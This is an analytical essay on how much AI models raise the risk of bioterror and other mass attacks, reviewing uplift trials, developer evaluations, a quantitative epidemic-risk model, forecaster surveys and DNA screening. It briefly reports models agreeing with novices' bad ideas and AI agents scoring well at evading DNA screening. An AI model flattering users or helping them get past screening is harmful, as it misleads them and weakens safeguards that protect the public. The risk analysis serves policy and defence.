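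The result surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that, before the result was known, the median forecaster in a group of experts and skilled amateurs expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The ratio between the two forecasts, 2.25, does lie within the trial's interval, though. The forecasters certainly overestimated how easy the work was, but it is less certain that they misjudged how much AI would help.

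One model that the participants could use, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026). But a beginner may not know what to ask, or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences for one of the tasks, and participants who used them more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos can show manual techniques. This fits the older evidence that written instructions are a poor substitute for practice.

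Hong and colleagues made the work easier than an attacker would find it by supplying a working laboratory and the materials, splitting the work into separate tasks, and switching off the models' safety filters. But the trial may also understate the danger, because a determined attacker could continue for longer than eight weeks or start with some training.

The main limitation is that the participants worked between June and August 2025, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. No published trial appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, so the best measurement of AI's effect on laboratory skill is more than a year out of date.

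An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), asked Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to put new DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a small protein. It had at most ten participants, too few to settle the question.

### Planning and analysis on a computer

AI has helped novices far more when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) across eight sets of biology problems. The lower end of that interval is slightly above the upper end of Hong's. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not using the models' full ability.

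*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The two trials also differ in how they were scored. In the trial that measured accuracy on a set of questions, each correct answer counted, while the core sequence earned no credit unless every step worked. Someone who is right four times as often on separate questions could still fail at a long procedure nearly every time.

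Early studies found that chatbots helped little with attack planning. The review describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. In a RAND exercise, teams planned a biological attack with or without a chatbot, and experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Those teams used models from the summer of 2023, which are now very old, so the studies are weak evidence about current models.

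### What developers report about their own models

Most of the newer evidence comes from companies assessing models they want to release. They have access that outsiders lack, but they also choose the test, the comparison and the threshold.

According to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with stricter safeguards because of what it could do in biology, but admitted it was unsure how uplift in tests translates to the real world. Both companies have since released stronger models. In exercises run by Google and Anthropic, AI generally made experts faster but confused novices, partly by agreeing with their bad ideas. If that is still true, AI might increase the danger from the few people who already have training more than the danger from the many who don't.

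Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) used a more careful design. It tested people with little or no relevant education on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. One group planned an imaginary attack with a search engine, a second planned with AI, and a third planned without AI and then used AI to revise its plans. This let the study measure AI's help with writing a plan separately from its help with improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

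Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological scenarios, one of four domains, and that result needs repeating. They tested two kinds of uplift in each domain, which makes eight comparisons. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about one in three. A better plan also doesn't show that the participants could carry out an attack, since they never had to obtain or build anything or avoid the police.

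The newest assessment, the developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), is the least informative about what AI adds. It concludes, partly from an uplift study with human participants, that Beam adds an "immaterial" amount to biological weapons capability. For chemical weapons, it relies on multiple-choice questions. The models it compared scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, and guessing would score 25%. According to the report, a high score doesn't show that a model could help someone make or use a weapon.

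Its conclusion about biology compares Beam with AI models that anyone can already download, not with a search engine. That comparison is sensible for deciding whether releasing one more model would make things worse, but it can't measure the combined effect of all the models. If each of eight successive models gave novices a 10% better chance than the one before, every developer could call its own contribution small even though novices' chances had more than doubled.

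## How much AI tools could raise the number and severity of mass attacks

Trials can measure how much a chatbot helps volunteers with a task, but they can't show how many more people would attack or die if anyone could get that help. An estimate also has to include how many people want to kill, how long they keep trying and how many are stopped. Nobody has good figures for these, so forecasts of AI's effect range from barely noticeable to tens of thousands of deaths a year.

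The argument for a large increase is that few people have both the skill and the wish to kill many others, and AI might give the skill to people who have only the wish. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He says a disturbed loner can attack a school but can't release a plague, while someone who could release one usually has years of training and a career, and so a lot to lose.

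The computer scientist Bill Joy had the same worry in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to put mass destruction within reach of individuals, because they would require knowledge but no large facilities or rare materials. No individual has caused destruction on that scale in the quarter-century since. Joy may have been early, or he may have overlooked how much practical skill applying the knowledge would require.

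Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argued in 2025 that people exaggerate this practical barrier. They pointed to Breivik, who built a working car bomb without formal training. They also found that AI models from 2024 could accurately describe how to recreate a live virus. But a beginner can't necessarily follow an accurate description, and the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial mostly couldn't. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

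### A model of lone actors and epidemics

Righetti put numbers on the argument for one kind of attack, in which up to five people deliberately cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. His model, published by the research organisation GovAI, multiplies six factors:

**expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D**

A is the number of people worldwide who could afford the equipment. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and O is the share of those who could also complete the other steps, such as getting materials and avoiding the police. R is the share who would try in a given year, E is the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and D is the average number of deaths if it does.

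Righetti then imagines an AI system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can produce a virus as hard to make as influenza within three months. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of experts rates "satisfactory". In the laboratory trial, chatbots from mid-2025 fell far short of the ten-point threshold.

The table gives Righetti's central estimates, with arrows where the AI system changes them. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

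| | Biologists with doctorates | Other science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford it (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could manage the rest (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable people | 20,100 → 40,200 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
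| Share of the total risk | 74% → 21% | 19% → 60% | 6% → 18% |

Righetti sets E at 20% and D at 2.5 million deaths, both with and without AI. E combines three rough judgements: a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it spreads. These multiply to 16%, so 20% is a generous rounding.

In Righetti's simulation, AI raises the number of capable people 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but raises the annual probability of an epidemic only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. The probability rises less mainly because nearly all the newcomers come from groups that Righetti thinks are much less likely to attack. Biologists with doctorates make up about a sixth of the capable people today but account for three-quarters of the risk, and AI only doubles their number.

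The risk rises sevenfold partly because Righetti assumes that people in the other two groups would try twice as often once they had a better chance of success. If nobody became more willing to try, the risk would rise about fourfold.

Multiplying the printed inputs doesn't exactly reproduce the simulation's results. It gives 124,100 capable people and an annual probability of 0.16% without AI, and about 1.13 million people and 1.14% with it. The simulation draws each factor at random from a range, multiplies them and repeats this 100,000 times, and the median result needn't equal the product of the central estimates. Two tables also give different values for the same factor, 33% and 26%, and the row for O is labelled as the share who would be caught but contains the share who would succeed.

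The uncertainty is much larger than these discrepancies. Righetti's 90% interval for the annual probability runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to 12.75% with it. His headline figures for deaths, 2,000 a year without AI and 14,000 with it, are medians. If the possible results follow a log-normal curve, they are so skewed that the averages would be about four times as high. An average is the better guide for policy because it gives full weight to the small chance of an enormous number of deaths.

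### How often people would try

The intent rate, R, is the hardest factor to estimate, because no lone actor is known to have tried to cause an epidemic. Righetti therefore looked at comparable events, and judged that about two science graduates in 30 years had sought a biological agent and might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one. That comes to about 0.01 per million people a year. He also multiplied the number of people with certain extreme beliefs by how often extremists act violently, which gave between 0.00002 and 0.01 per million.

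He also used plots to assassinate American presidents, counting 32 in 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. This denominator looks wrong if it means the American population, which accumulates 400 million person-years in little more than a year. Dividing the 32 plots since the Second World War by roughly 19 billion person-years gives 0.002 per million, about a fiftieth of his rate. He may have had a narrower population in mind.

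His final rates are low, but they apply to 220 million people. If people who lack the skill tried as often as those who have it, about 2.6 people a year would spend at least a month trying to make an epidemic virus. A University of Maryland database lists only 13 cases of people pursuing *any* biological agent between 1993 and 2024, or about 0.4 a year.

Such records surely miss some attempts. Several experts told Righetti that the true number of Americans who intend to use ricin is more than 30 times the public count. But his rate for people without a science degree, 0.01 per million, is already close to the rate at which Americans carry out mass public shootings, and he thinks epidemic terrorism is probably at least ten times rarer than those shootings. The comparison isn't exact, because a month of effort is much less than a completed attack, but his rates still seem more likely to be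 too high than too low.

Changing every intent rate by a factor of ten changes the result by about the same factor. With AI, the annual probability would be about 10% if the rates were ten times Righetti's estimates and 0.1% if they were a tenth of them. The lower figure is below his central estimate of the risk without AI. He considers a range of a factor of ten either way plausible for biologists and other science graduates.

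How much AI multiplies the risk depends on whether skilled people are more or less willing than others to attempt an attack. Righetti assumes that biologists attempt attacks ten times as often as other science graduates, while Amodei thinks skill and motive may be negatively correlated. The next table varies only the biologists' rate and keeps the other inputs as printed.

| Biologists who try each year, per million | Annual risk without AI | Annual risk with AI | Increase |
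|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25% | 3.31% | 2.7-fold |
| 0.3 (Righetti's estimate) | 0.16% | 1.14% | 7-fold |
| 0.03 | 0.05% | 0.92% | 17-fold |
| 0.003 | 0.04% | 0.90% | 21-fold |

The last row is close to Amodei's view that experts are the least willing to attack. In that row, AI multiplies the risk by 21 instead of 7, but it adds slightly less risk in absolute terms, because the total starts lower and most of the added risk comes from novices. Whether Amodei is right about experts therefore makes little difference to how many people AI would endanger.

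There is little evidence that skilled people are less willing to commit mass attacks. The earlier rates for pilots and biologists suggest they are more willing, but suicide explains much of the pilots' rate, and the biologists' rate is based on one case.

### How long people keep trying

Making a virus takes months, and many would-be attackers would give up first. Righetti estimates that about half of them drop out each time the required time doubles. Counting only people who have already spent a month on the attempt, the share still trying after t months is roughly:

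**share still trying = 1 / t**

About a third would last three months, a sixth six months, and 8% a year. He based this on past terrorist plots and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts and skilled amateur forecasters, and checked it against how long people keep up diets and gym memberships. The plots suggest more persistence than the formula, with 5% to 45% lasting a year. The survey's median answer was about 5%. Plots recorded in databases probably involve unusually persistent people, so the lower figures may be more accurate.

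In the survey's median answers, a science graduate's chance of making the virus was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Few people would keep going for a year, but those who did would account for 63% of all successes. Even if all of them succeeded, they would be only 8% of those who started, short of the 11% in Righetti's scenario. To reach that figure, AI would also have to help people who give up within a few months.

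A weakness of Righetti's model is that it adds the ten percentage points gained in a three-month trial to the success rate of everyone who starts. Researchers can pay volunteers to stay for three months, but Righetti estimates that two-thirds of attackers would have stopped by then. If science graduates who lasted three months gained ten points and the others gained nothing, the success rate of all the graduates who started would rise by about three points. With the other inputs unchanged, the annual risk would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

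The estimate could also be too low. People who kept trying for longer would probably gain more than ten points, and quicker progress might persuade more people to continue. But Amodei, too, accepts that a months-long process may demand more patience than most disturbed people have, even with an AI guiding them.

### What other forecasters think

Six experts and five highly rated forecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. Their median for the annual probability of an epidemic rose from 0.1% without AI (range 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% with it (0.1% to 3.3%). The experts alone expected a smaller change, from 0.2% to 0.6%. Their median for deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year.

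This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers read Righetti's reasoning before answering, which probably pulled their estimates towards his. Some of them also disagreed so strongly about individual factors that their 90% ranges didn't overlap, and a stable median can hide that kind of disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey is more independent, since its 46 experts and 22 forecasters answered without seeing Righetti's estimates. They estimated the risk of human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, a higher threshold than his but a wider range of causes. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With mandatory screening of DNA orders and strong safeguards on companies' AI models, the estimate fell to 0.4%, eliminating about nine-tenths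 of the increase.

According to the institute, an AI model had reached that level by April 2025, years earlier than most of the experts expected. Taken literally, their answers would mean that the risk had already increased fivefold, which is hard to accept given how little AI helped novices in the laboratory trial later that year. Many of the experts probably assumed that an AI good at troubleshooting would also be good at teaching beginners.

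AI could also make an epidemic deadlier by helping to identify more dangerous viruses. Righetti's scenario quadruples the average number of deaths in an epidemic, which raises median deaths from 14,000 to 52,000, while the annual probability rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%. As with terrorism in general, a few extreme outcomes account for most of the deaths. For ordinary epidemics, most of his sources imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers this to 0.4 million to 1.1 million.

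### DNA order screening

To make a virus from its genetic sequence, an attacker needs physical DNA, however good a chatbot's advice is. Laboratories usually order this DNA from specialist companies, many of which compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls this step a critical control point, because it is where a design on a computer becomes a real molecule.

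Screening DNA orders matters more as skill becomes more common. Suppose stricter screening halved the share of novices who could manage the practical side but did not affect biologists, who have an everyday reason to order DNA. With Righetti's published inputs, this would cut the annual risk by only 0.02 percentage points today. In his AI scenario, it would cut the risk by 0.45 percentage points, from 1.14% to 0.69%. AI would then multiply the risk about fivefold instead of sevenfold.

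It is unclear how well screening works now. When Righetti wrote in 2025, government guidelines were not legally binding and companies applied them unevenly. The median expert in the institute's survey thought only 10% of science graduates could get the DNA for a dangerous virus, even without mandatory screening. But a large group gave much higher figures, some citing private tests, and Righetti treats the 10% as a minimum.

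AI may also weaken screening. Many screening systems look for similarity to known threats, so they may miss a new sequence that does the same thing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on a benchmark that included evading screening. Screening does less to stop insiders, who may already have access to dangerous material at work. It could considerably reduce the danger from novices, but it needs to improve as the design tools do.

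### The sceptics' case

Many terrorism researchers think models like Righetti's rest on a mistaken view of how terrorists behave. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes terrorist groups as conservative because they work under pressure, and a new weapon that fails wastes money and can expose the whole group. Guns and bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade because they work well enough. CSIS expects a "modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" but not a large increase in sophisticated attacks.

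The history of past fears about technology supports this view. Terrorists adopted television and social media quickly but have mostly kept to simple weapons. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists could cause mass disruption with a few keystrokes, yet no one has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Governments also can't use the time and money they spend on imagined disasters to guard against knife and vehicle attacks.

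CSIS gives further reasons to doubt that AI will lead to biological attacks. Biology is unpredictable, so a weapon that works on a computer may not work in practice. Most groups want political change, and an epidemic could kill their own supporters. Attackers also fail because of stress, inexperience and poor organisation, which better information doesn't fix.

These are good reasons to think that AI won't transform the typical terrorist group, but they are weaker evidence about the rare person who wants to kill indiscriminately. CSIS makes an exception for cults and for people the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who want society to collapse and have no supporters to lose. Righetti's estimates require only a few such people a year worldwide, and evidence that thousands of other terrorists prefer guns doesn't show that these few don't exist.

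The history of simple weapons also can't settle what people would do if a complex one became easy. Attackers sometimes adopt a new method quickly once others show that it works. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Although they attribute the spread so far to human skill, not AI, and cartels have far more money than a lone actor, a prediction based on the cartels' behavior before 2020 would have been far too low.

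In *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, the defence analyst Ryan Brobst agrees that biological attacks receive too much attention, but thinks AI could make conventional attacks much deadlier, since many of them fail because of incompetence and poor logistics. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing with the much deadlier Oklahoma City bombing and says that better access to information explains much of the difference.

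This example doesn't support him very well. Both sets of bombers had written instructions. The Oklahoma City bombers also had military training and far more explosives, neither of which a chatbot could have supplied. He also compares the San Bernardino shooting, by a married couple, with the 2015 Paris attacks, by an organised network, but a chatbot would not have given the couple more attackers.

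### Simple and complex attacks

AI could do little to increase the number of simple attacks, because most people who want to carry one out already know enough to do it. The United States has averaged 3.3 mass public shootings a year since 1966. If AI helped 10% more people to carry one out, there would be one extra shooting every three years, and researchers would need decades to distinguish that increase from chance.

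Bombings have more room to increase. Nearly half of the American terrorist bombers' attempts failed, so perfect AI help could have produced at most 1.8 times as many successes from the same attempts. AI could also have encouraged more people to try bombing. Some of them would otherwise have used a gun, and if their bombs failed, AI would have made their attacks less deadly.

Even if AI made conventional attacks only slightly deadlier, many more people could die. If terrorists killed 10,000 people a year worldwide, for example, a 10% increase in the deadliness of their attacks would mean 1,000 extra deaths a year. Righetti's central estimate for epidemics is 12,000 extra deaths, but this falls to 1,200 if intent is a tenth of what he thinks. The two effects could therefore be about the same size, although the conventional deaths would occur every year and the epidemic deaths would probably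 come all at once or not at all.

A decade without a deliberate epidemic would be very weak evidence that sceptics were right about AI's effect on the risk. Righetti's estimates imply a 1.5% chance of at least one deliberate epidemic in ten years without AI and a 10% chance with it. Even if his AI scenario were exactly right, there would be a 90% chance of no such epidemic in that decade.

Kempkey and colleagues consider it likely that AI-assisted planning will raise the rate of attempted attacks and their success rate, but call an increase in severity only "a realistic possibility", because physical obstacles remain. On the British intelligence scale they use, "likely" means roughly 55% to 75% and "a realistic possibility" means 40% to just under 50%, so the two judgements are closer than they sound. They also predict only the direction of change, so an increase of just 1% in the success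 rate would make their prediction about it correct.

### Effects on motivation and detection

AI would add far more risk if it raised both people's capability and their willingness to attack than if it raised only one. Righetti tested this for science graduates, starting from about 2,000 deaths a year. Raising only their success rate in the laboratory to 10% gave fewer than 10,000 deaths, and raising only their intent rate to one per million gave fewer than 33,000. Raising both gave more than 100,000.

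AI tools may make people more willing to attempt a mass attack by making it look easier. Long conversations with a chatbot may also make them more willing. CSIS thinks a chatbot could take the place of a recruiter or mentor by answering questions and validating grievances, though it also notes that most isolated people never become terrorists and most propaganda fails. A chatbot could also talk someone out of an attack. Nobody has measured whether chatbots radicalise people more often than they dissuade them, and if a chatbot radicalised one user in ten million, a trial would be very unlikely to detect it.

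AI could also help the police. CSIS lists tools that translate intercepted calls, find suspicious purchases and connect scattered records. These could be useful once there is a reason to investigate someone, but in a scan of the whole population, false alarms would still far outnumber real threats. If officials trusted a computer's score too much, they might investigate harmless people and miss the real plot.

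By the formula used earlier for manuals, the police can offset the small help AI gives with simple attacks much more easily than the large help it might give with complex ones. In Righetti's scenario, AI raises a science graduate's chance of success in the laboratory from 1% to 11%. To cancel that gain, the authorities would have to stop 91% of the people who used AI. AI could therefore reduce the number of shootings while increasing the risk of an epidemic.

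Much of this depends on whether anyone can see what an attacker asks. A company can report a conversation on its own service, but not one with a downloaded model running on the attacker's computer. In May 2026, CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models that anyone could download from the website Hugging Face. Many are probably too weak to help much with a complex attack, but CSIS thinks the newest are not far behind those of the large companies.
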